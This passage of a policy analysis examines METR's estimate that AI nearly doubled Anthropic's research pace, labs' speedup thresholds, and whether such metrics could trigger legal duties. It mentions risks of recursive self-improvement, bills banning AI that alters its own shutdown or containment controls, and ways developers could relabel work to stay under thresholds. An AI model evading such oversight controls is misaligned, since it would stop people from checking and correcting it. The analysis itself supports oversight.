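According to thezvi, Anthropic had already estimated its own speedup at 1.5 or more in the system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, and at about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, Infobae reports.

The three figures are compatible. Both of Anthropic's estimates lie within METR's confidence interval, and the rise between them is what we would expect if the faster pace continued. They aren't independent confirmations, though, because METR used Anthropic's index and many of the same models, so a problem with the index would affect all three.

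In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models had reached the top of many of its tests. The judgement does not necessarily contradict METR's doubling, because METR compares the present pace with an earlier one, whereas Anthropic compares it with what the pace would now be without AI.

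In the example above, Anthropic's models would be improving by 28.5 points a year, 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Without the 10.8 points that AI contributed to the acceleration, they would be improving by 17.7 points a year. The actual pace would be 1.6 times that. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI had not doubled its pace, even if the pace had nearly doubled.

Still, METR and Anthropic disagreed about the summer. After reading both the public and private versions of the August report, METR concluded, according to KSL, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In the companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

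### The public trend

The public record shows much less change. Epoch AI's trend for the best public models is 14 points a year, and OpenAI's trend for its own models is 16.4. Neither suggests that the pace across the industry has doubled.

This doesn't refute METR's estimate. Epoch AI's trend follows whichever company has the best public model, so Anthropic could have sped up for much of the year without steepening the trend if it was catching up with a competitor. Public scores also leave out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. The two indices use different benchmarks, so a point on the AECI may not equal a point on Epoch AI's index.

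But the two trends can't diverge indefinitely if Anthropic keeps releasing its best models. With the illustrative figures, a company that starts level with the public frontier and gains 28.5 points a year would be 14.5 points ahead after a year if everyone else kept gaining 14. That is about the gain from ten times as much training compute. If no such lead appears and the public trend doesn't steepen, the most likely explanations are that Anthropic's acceleration was temporary, that the AECI overstated it, or that the company was holding back its best models.

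### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

In September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips, which is a separate question from whether its pace has increased. They judged that the feedback from AI to AI research was "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though it appeared to be getting stronger. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, and one of his co-authors work at METR.

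Their model follows the efficiency of AI software, which they define by how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. By one measure, matching the early language model GPT-2 took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019. Better software affects further research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which can help with the search. The total feedback is

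E = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

where e₁ is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when existing software gets 1% better, apart from any help from AI. The second term is the AI loop: e₃ is the percentage gain in AI capabilities from 1% better software, and e₂ is the percentage gain in new improvements from 1% more capable AI.

If E is above 1, each gain more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next, and progress accelerates even with a fixed number of people and chips. If E is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs keep growing. In most industries, e₁ alone is well below 1, which is why they need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

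AI can double the pace of progress even when E stays below 1. In this model, if growth in people and chips alone adds x to the growth rate of research, and the elasticities stay constant, software eventually improves at a rate of x/(1 − E). Suppose x is 30% a year and e₁ is 0.4. Without the AI loop, software improves by 30% ÷ 0.6, or 50% a year. If e₂ is 0.5 and e₃ is 0.6, the AI loop adds 0.3, E becomes 0.7, and software improves by 100% a year. Progress would still fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

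METR's result and the September paper are therefore compatible. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve while the company keeps growing, and Cunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if the company stopped growing. The pace might double on the way to self-sustaining acceleration, but it might also double if AI gave research a large boost that later levelled off. Both are consistent with the paper, since the strength of the feedback can change and even a self-sustaining acceleration may not last.

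The paper's threshold is a 15% rise in AI R&D productivity for each extra point on Epoch AI's index, compared with its estimate of 9% so far. At 15% a point, productivity doubles every five points, and at 9% it doubles about every eight. Anthropic's staff polls allow a rough comparison. If the reported gain took four months to double from about six to twelve, and the models improved by 28.5 points a year, then they improved by 9.5 points in that time and reported productivity rose by about 7.6% a point, well below the threshold. To reach 15%, reported productivity would have had to double in about two months. The staff's answers are too unreliable to settle the question, but even taken at face value they don't show that the threshold has been reached.

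Some readers of METR's assessment expect AI-driven acceleration to become self-sustaining soon. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. thezvi says that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. These extrapolations assume that each gain in capability will speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The September paper judged that this condition was not yet met.

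METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the following 12 months. This makes further acceleration more plausible, but METR is not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Continued progress also does not imply self-sustaining acceleration, since progress can continue because Anthropic keeps buying chips.

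More data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside AI companies, how those companies divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, including historical data on efficiency and records that tie progress to particular employees. With that data, economists could base the 9% estimate on changes in the research itself instead of engineers' self-reports.

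## Company safety rules that set a speedup threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that sets how much AI can speed up their research before they must take stronger precautions. These rules are voluntary, but they work much like a legal trigger, requiring action when a measured quantity reaches a set value. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had not reached its threshold, and in November it announced that it had. METR concluded that Anthropic might already have crossed it in July. Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the rule, so better data alone would not have settled it.

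### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold belongs to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it plans to take as its models become more capable. In the version that took effect in July 2026, the company calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, two conditions have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
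- AI's automation of AI R&D plausibly explains this, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours describes the threshold as making two years of progress in one. The progress multiplier therefore has to reach 2, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Cotra's summary doesn't include a minimum time that the new pace must last. An expected doubling counts, so Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed without waiting for a year of results.

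The baseline has changed over time. In 2025 versions of the policy, Anthropic used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024 and looked at the most capable model in the world. It estimated that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one would then mean roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35) in a single year. Replacing an average with the fastest sustained rate makes a threshold harder to reach, other things being equal, because the fastest stretch is at least as fast as the average. Anthropic also updated the threshold shortly before applying it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed the change in a section on the "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" and also gave the verdict.

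According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. It doesn't have to stop development at that point, although the first version of the policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and replaced it with goals that it publishes and grades itself on, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

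### The levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI R&D. An AI agent that does research better than human scientists would show this, and so would producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, if that pace lasted several months.

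Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one level for acceleration and one for automation. The company reaches the acceleration level when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

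| Level | Quantity | Baseline | How long it must last | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Pace of progress doubles, with AI a plausible cause | Fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | No set period, and an expected doubling counts | Stronger security and internal monitoring |
| OpenAI High, 2025 | Help worth one research engineer per researcher | Researchers' work in 2024 | No set period | Stronger security |
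| OpenAI Critical, 2025 | Full automation, or progress five times as fast | Progress in 2024 | Several months, for the speed test | A halt until suitable safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind acceleration, 2025 | Progress "substantially" faster because of AI | Historical rates | No set period | Stronger security |

Each of the three companies decides for itself whether it has reached a level. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the decision about Mythos Preview depended mostly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement.

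These rules would classify the same research differently. A company that had doubled its research pace because of AI would meet Anthropic's conditions but fall far short of OpenAI's Critical level. If OpenAI's models improved by 14 points a year in 2024, the Critical level would require five times that pace, or 70 points a year, and OpenAI now reports 16.4. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no numerical threshold, so its managers would have to decide whether a multiplier of 1.3 is "substantial".

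OpenAI's High level concerns how much AI increases output rather than the pace of progress. In the poll of OpenAI researchers, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This comparison is close to a test of whether OpenAI has reached the High level, and the answers suggest that it has, at least as the level was worded in 2025. But a preference between two kinds of help is weaker evidence than measuring what people produce with each.

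### How Anthropic applied its threshold

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August 2026. The report covered the period to 15 July and disclosed Model 2, an internal model the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and rated the risk from automated R&D as low.

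In the system card for Opus 5.5, published in September, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, as thezvi reports. That didn't rule out a doubling, but Anthropic evidently didn't consider the estimate enough to meet the threshold. In early November, it was still telling prospective investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

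According to 80,000 Hours, METR used Anthropic's private numbers to calculate a speedup of 1.97, which would make "less than a factor of 2" literally true. But nobody can measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the 1.97 was about as uncertain as METR's main estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8), and nothing else was known about the pace, there was roughly a 45% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. It would then be reasonable both for Anthropic to say that it did not believe it had reached the threshold and for METR to call it plausible that Anthropic had.

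With data this uncertain, how much proof a company requires matters as much as the threshold. By the same rough calculation, if Anthropic declared a crossing only when it was 95% sure that the pace had doubled, the measured multiplier would have to reach about 2.6. If it declared one as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling with 95% confidence, a multiplier of about 1.5 would be enough, the figure it published in September. Cotra's summary suggests the lower standard of proof for the cause, which only has to be plausible, but doesn't specify how sure the company must be about the pace.

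McCandlish responded on the day of METR's review, in the post that ETV Bharat quotes. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, where it stands against the policy, and new safety and security measures. The next day, Cotra published her own comparison of METR's assessment with the policy, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

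According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic stated in a later stock market filing that it had crossed its threshold, based on both how fast it was progressing and what it expected from its next models. The company added that it was evaluating the implications.

### What the dispute turned on

The table below shows how much the result depends on how one applies the rule. It uses the earlier illustrative figures, in which Anthropic's models gained 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained 28.5 points a year since.

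| Way of applying the rule | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|
| All acceleration since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same, if the fastest sustained pace before AI was 18 points a year | 1.6 |
| The same, if that pace was 13 points a year | 2.2 |
| Only the part due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 1.7 |
| Without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| With one large jump in the scores left out | 1.4 |

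Only one of these figures is above 2, and it uses an invented baseline. Cotra's conclusion therefore holds only if "about twice as fast" counts as twice, or if the progress Anthropic expects is included. Either choice is reasonable for a rule meant to give early warning, and Anthropic included expected progress when it declared the threshold crossed.

METR's baseline differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code about halfway through that period. If AI was already speeding up research a little during that period, as it may have been, the pace without AI was lower and the true multiplier is higher than METR's estimate. METR also used the average pace over those 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic made faster progress for a while before AI helped much,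 the true multiplier is lower. Anthropic could settle this by giving the dates of its baseline and the number of points its models gained in that time.

People also disagree about whether the whole acceleration counts or only AI's part of it. In Cotra's summary, the pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible explanation, so the whole acceleration counts if AI caused most of it. In August, Anthropic discussed whether AI itself had doubled the pace, which is a stricter test. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times its original level before AI alone would have doubled it. If AI causes half, the pace has to reach 3 times that level. METR's best estimate is a multiplier of about 2, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, which meets only the looser test.

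Anthropic's best models are internal, and the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7 without the newest ones. This rule should count internal models because they do the research. A rule limited to released models would never include Model 2. The August report also covered only the period up to 15 July, and Models 3 and 4 finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express. Both sides could have been right when they wrote, since METR's assessment of the pace described October. But METR also reviewed the July models specifically, so the newer models can't explain the whole disagreement.

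The meaning of "sustained" is harder to settle. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. If he is right, Anthropic had met neither condition, because the doubling would not last and computing power would explain much of it.

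METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster than before doesn't fully answer Ord. A company's compute can grow steadily while the size of its largest training run rises in steps. Suppose a company's compute triples every year, and it trains a big new model every two years. Each big model then uses nine times as much compute as the last. At 15 points for a tenfold increase, this adds about 14 points at once, close to the additional 13.5 points in the example. The scores would appear to accelerate in the year of the big run, even though the company's compute was growing no faster than before.

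The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the scores were the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. If he is right, outsiders can't test whether the acceleration meets the rule's threshold.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he ended up convinced by it.

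### The case that the threshold worked

Anthropic had committed to a number in advance, which gave outsiders a specific claim to check. Anthropic had invited METR's work, which 80,000 Hours presents as a test of the August claim. McCandlish writes that the process began earlier in the year, "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", so the threshold was probably one of several reasons for the invitation. METR could then publish a conclusion that embarrassed the company.

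The November review was also more useful than its predecessor. METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, mainly found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR could say that a specific claim about specific models might be wrong. It could do so partly because a threshold for the pace of progress remains informative after models have reached the top of a fixed set of tests, as Anthropic's had.

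Anthropic then declared that the threshold had been crossed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. The company had a lot to lose, as it planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before costs. Investors might welcome news of faster progress, but they might also worry about delays and regulation. Either way, a false statement in the filing carried legal risk under securities law, which gave Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate than its own policy did.

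### The case that it failed

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic recognised this about four months late. It finished training at least two more models in that time. At twice the old pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months used to, so a delay in recognising acceleration matters more as progress gets faster. The expectation clause should have prevented the delay. By August, Anthropic had asked METR to study the acceleration because it expected more of it, and it could have declared the threshold crossed on that basis.

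The company also decided what its own rule meant. When the August report appeared, thezvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a leading AI company had a model that technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, it would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If a model was obviously dangerous but hadn't crossed the threshold, he expected companies to act responsibly and treat it as if it had. He would still prefer them to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment adds little to the company's judgement at the time.

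Contrary to part of his prediction, Anthropic acknowledged crossing the threshold, but it is hard to identify anything it did as a result. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a filing of 26 October. If this was the same delay, as the blog assumes, the company chose it before METR published its findings and while it still thought it might soon meet the threshold. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't confirm the length of the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR's assessment.

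Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company may use the model for alignment, security and safety work during that time, and it decides for itself which projects qualify. The wait gives staff time to look for problems before they use the model to build its successor. It would slow research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

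Suppose the new model would double the gain in labour from AI, as staff reported for the best internal model compared with Mythos 5. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, research would go about two thirds as fast without the new model as with it (1 ÷ 2^0.55 ≈ 0.68). Over 14 days, Anthropic would lose about four and a half days of research per model. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic trained other internal models between Mythos 5 and the best internal model, so each step was smaller.

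## Whether any of these measures could trigger a legal duty or ban

None of the measures of AI's effect on research is reliable enough to trigger a ban, but several could trigger a duty to report or to admit inspectors, where a mistake would do far less harm. Anthropic set its own threshold, measured its own progress and decided when it had crossed the threshold. If a law contained such a threshold, a regulator or a court would decide, and a developer facing a halt could contest every step of the measurement.

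### What existing laws measure

Whether a law on advanced AI covers a developer depends mostly on how much computation the developer used to train a model, and sometimes also on revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds.

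These laws contain little about AI that does AI research. The preamble to the EU Act mentions models that train other models as a possible risk. The code of practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risk. It also treats AI that creates or improves AI models on its own as one way people could lose control. But the code sets no level of automation at which a new duty begins.

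The EU AI Act may also miss the models that matter most. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could use its best internal model for months of research without ever putting it on the market, and how far the Act covers such use is debatable.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But it doesn't mention automated AI R&D or specify which figures they must report. Toner and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the first transparency laws did not focus on indicators of automated AI R&D. In September, Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules still either failed to cover internal research adequately or didn't specify any indicators.

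California has since created a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

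### Why computing power and revenue are easy triggers

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before the run begins:

calculations = chips × calculations per chip per second × share of capacity in use × seconds

If 30,000 chips can each do 10^15 calculations a second and run at 40% of capacity, together they do 1.2 × 10^19 a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 calculations after about 96 days. At 50% of capacity, they reach it after about 77 days. An inspector can compare the developer's figure with purchase records and electricity use. The two sides might disagree about the percentage, but both know what to measure.

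Revenue is even easier, because accountants already check it at large companies. Neither figure requires estimating what would have happened without AI.

Both triggers identify large developers, but neither measures how they do their research. Two companies that train equally large models and earn the same revenue have the same duties, even if staff do all the research at one and AI agents do nearly all of it at the other. A rich laboratory that sells nothing can stay below a revenue threshold. As training methods improve, 10^26 calculations produce a more capable model, so the level of risk at that threshold changes each year.

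NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wants rules that depend on what models can do, not on company size. OpenAI would still apply them only to the few companies that build the most powerful models. Critics close to the White House suspect that the leading companies want rules that raise costs for smaller competitors.

### Proposals for mandatory disclosure

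OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September 2026. The request covers testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must go through before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also backs independent audits under a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for both mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

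A release test would catch a dangerous product, but a model that speeds up research does so as soon as its developer starts using it internally. Other proposals address internal use more directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports on the fraction of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of algorithmic improvement, and how companies decide to give their research agents wider use. They would also ask each company how it splits research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, information economists need to estimate the returns to research effort.

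Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, explains that federal evaluators could ask developers for their own metrics on AI-driven development, including estimates of work completed without human review. Evaluators would also have to test directly whether a new model can do AI R&D by itself. But participation would remain voluntary and companies would have no new obligations, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, so a developer that disliked a request could leave the programme.

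In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes that Congress begin with a joint committee. It describes the potential threat from automated AI R&D as serious and urgent enough that Congress should act decisively.

### Bills that would restrict AI research by AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human abilities "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. People who tried to evade the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty",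 as the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls it. The bill has little chance of passing in the present Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

In a statement reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If "instead of humans" means that nobody is involved, the halt would apply only to work at AL5, and Anthropic has reported no work at that level. If it includes any research task that a person used to do, the halt would cover much of the work at every leading AI company.

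Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license training and deployment, and independent auditors inside each leading company would report to it.

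A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The sponsors' descriptions of these bills contain no speedup figure or automation share. That avoids the measurement problem but creates others, such as deciding whether an agent that fixes a bug in the code for training its successor has improved itself. Dean Ball pointed out in February 2026 that no specific law limited what companies could do with systems that came out of recursive self-improvement. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he nevertheless opposed new standards for the time being because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. His doubts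 apply to legal definitions of self-improvement as well as to numerical thresholds.

### Five tests for a trigger

A trigger for a legal duty should pass five tests:

- A court can tell from the definition what counts.
- An outsider can check the data.
- If the rule is about how much AI speeds up research, there is a sound estimate of what would have happened without it.
- The developer can't easily change the figure without changing how it does research.
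- The result arrives while there is still time to act.

In the United States, the first test has become stricter. Courts used to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term, but without such a provision, a judge would have to decide what a phrase like "substantially faster" means. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) therefore goes somewhat too far when it concludes that Congress must now put precise definitions into the law because it can no longer leave them to agencies.

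The table applies the tests to seven measures, with training computation for comparison.

| Measure | Clear definition | Outside check | Counterfactual | Hard to game | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup in a randomized trial | Yes | Yes | Good, if people submit all their tasks | Partly | No |
| Share of code written by AI | Partly | Yes, with access to code records | None | No | Yes |
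| Staff survey | Partly | Partly | Imagined by staff | No | Yes |
| Automation share | Partly | Partly | None | No | Yes |
| Task success rate | Partly | Partly | None | No | Yes |
| Slope of a capability index | Partly | Only with access to internal models | Past pace, whatever its causes | Partly | No |
| Computing power spent on research agents | Mostly | Yes, with access to usage records | None | Partly | Yes |
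| Training computation | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Mostly | Yes |

Only the trial and the slope compare current work with an observed baseline, and both are slow. The quick measures record how much companies use AI, or how well it does on particular tasks, so they can rise without any gain in research. A rule aimed at acceleration needs an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, but a rule that only requires companies to report heavy use of AI does not.

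Of these measures, computing power spent on research agents most closely resembles the trigger in existing laws, because computers already record it. Its main weakness is its definition. If a company uses 10% of its computing power to run agents and another 60% for experiments that those agents launch, its agents account for either 10% or 70%, depending on whether the law includes the experiments. A legislature could settle that in one sentence, but it would be harder to separate research agents from agents that build products, since the same agent may fix a customer's bug and a training script on the same day.

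### When each rule would have taken effect

The published figures show roughly when a rule based on each measure would have started to apply. The thresholds below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Rule | When it would have applied |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the merged code | By late 2025 at Anthropic |
| The median employee surveyed reports twice the output | November 2025 at Anthropic |
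| Research agents run for more hours than researchers work | Between May and mid-August 2026 at OpenAI |
| AI leads a quarter of AI R&D work | By August 2026 at Anthropic |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Disputed, from July 2026 at Anthropic |
| Agents finish half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help | Not by October 2026 at OpenAI |
| A randomized trial finds a task speedup of 2 over working without AI | Not by the end of November 2026 |
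| AI does any AI R&D work at AL5 | Not by August 2026 at Anthropic |

A ban on research once AI wrote most of a company's code would have applied very early. It would have stopped Anthropic when, by Amodei's estimates, the company's total gain from AI was still less than a fifth. Whether it applied to Google in early 2026 would have depended on the exact wording. Chan and colleagues noted that March that Google put the AI-written share of its new code at 50%, which meets a threshold of "at least half" but not "most".

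The AL5 ban has the opposite problem. It might take effect only after most of the acceleration it was meant to prevent, since by METR's account Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while AI was mainly assisting people. According to The Business Times, OpenAI maintains that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", so its promise not to pursue it until it is safe doesn't yet require the company to change anything.

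OpenAI came close to triggering the rule about task success. Its success rate would pass 50% in November or December if it kept improving as fast as it had since March. But a small change in how OpenAI classifies uncertain outcomes could move that date by months in either direction.

A rule triggered by a twofold speedup in progress would have led to litigation, because METR's interval for Anthropic includes 2. A company could argue in court that the best estimate, 1.9, is below the threshold, and a regulator could reply that much of the interval is above it. The outcome could also depend on whether the court was allowed to see the newest internal models' scores, which raise the estimate.

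### How a developer could stay below the line

Companies publish most of these figures voluntarily, and so far a high number has brought them publicity and some criticism. If a high number could also stop their research, they would have a strong reason to keep it low, and they could often do so without making false statements.

The simplest way for a company to lower its measured share of AI-led tasks is to relabel tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, a share of 26%. If the company split ten of the tasks that people lead into two each, the share would fall to 26 out of 110, or 24%. It would also fall to 24% if an engineer made one decision halfway through each of two AI-led tasks and the company rated them AL3, which doesn't count as AI-led. Work stays below AL5 as long as someone clicks a button to approve it.

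If OpenAI's researchers started sending every agent one short message during its task, the rate of success without human intervention could fall to zero, even though the agents would be doing the same work. A company could also delegate harder tasks because its agents have improved, which would lower the rate.

Staff surveys would become less reliable even if management never interfered, because many employees own shares in their company and would know that a high answer could delay its next model. In a trial, a company could propose participants who have worked on the same code for years, since METR's first trial suggests that AI helps them least. A rule based on the share of code written by AI would encourage programmers to retype a few lines or to count machine-generated files as human work.

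For a capability index, the easiest choice is which models to include. A developer could leave internal models out or simply wait to test them, and a model without a score can't steepen a slope. The baseline matters as much. A law might compare each year with the year before, so that nobody has to agree on when AI began to help. But a company whose pace doubles every two years would never break such a rule:

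| Year | Index points gained | Compared with the year before | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | – | – |
| 2 | 21 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 42 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

A fixed baseline would catch this company in its third year. But it would require an index that stays comparable for a decade, and benchmarks become too easy for new models within a year or two and need replacing.

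Spending on research agents is harder to hide because the agents need physical chips to run. But a company could still lower the figure it reports by moving agents to a product team, renting them from another firm or, if the law counts dollars, cutting its internal prices. A rule that counted calculations across the whole corporate group, including those run on rented computing power, would prevent most of these workarounds. Existing laws count the revenue of affiliated companies in a similar way.

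A trigger that depends on voluntary figures also penalises the companies that publish most. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and other researchers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, sets out five criteria, one of which is that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. If Anthropic's automation index could lead to a ban and a competitor had no index, the competitor would have good reason not to build one. The law would have to require all large developers to measure the same things before it attached any consequence to the results.

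### Why a slope arrives late

A capability index can't show a change of pace on the day it happens. Scores scatter around the trend, because some models turn out better than others and some benchmarks suit them better. If the scatter has a standard deviation of s points, and n models appear at equal intervals of d years, the standard error of the slope is

standard error = s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

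The next table assumes a scatter of three points and a new model every two months. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors.

| Models | Months covered | Margin of error, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | ±25 |
| 5 | 8 | ±11 |
| 7 | 12 | ±7 |
| 13 | 24 | ±2.6 |
| 19 | 36 | ±1.5 |

If the old pace was 15 points a year and the new one is 30, results from three models are too few to establish the increase with 95% confidence. Results from five are enough, but they take eight months to collect. By then the company has made as much progress as it used to make in 16 months.

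Distinguishing a pace of 30 from one of 28.5 (a multiplier of 2 from one of 1.9) would take 19 models and three years, even if everyone agreed on the old pace. A shorter gap between models would help, but models that share most of their training are also affected by the same chance factors, so ten versions of one model provide much less information than ten separate models.

A law could act in time by relying on forecasts, as Anthropic's policy does when it counts an expected doubling. However, forecasts are hard for a court to test.

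### Starting an inspection instead of a halt

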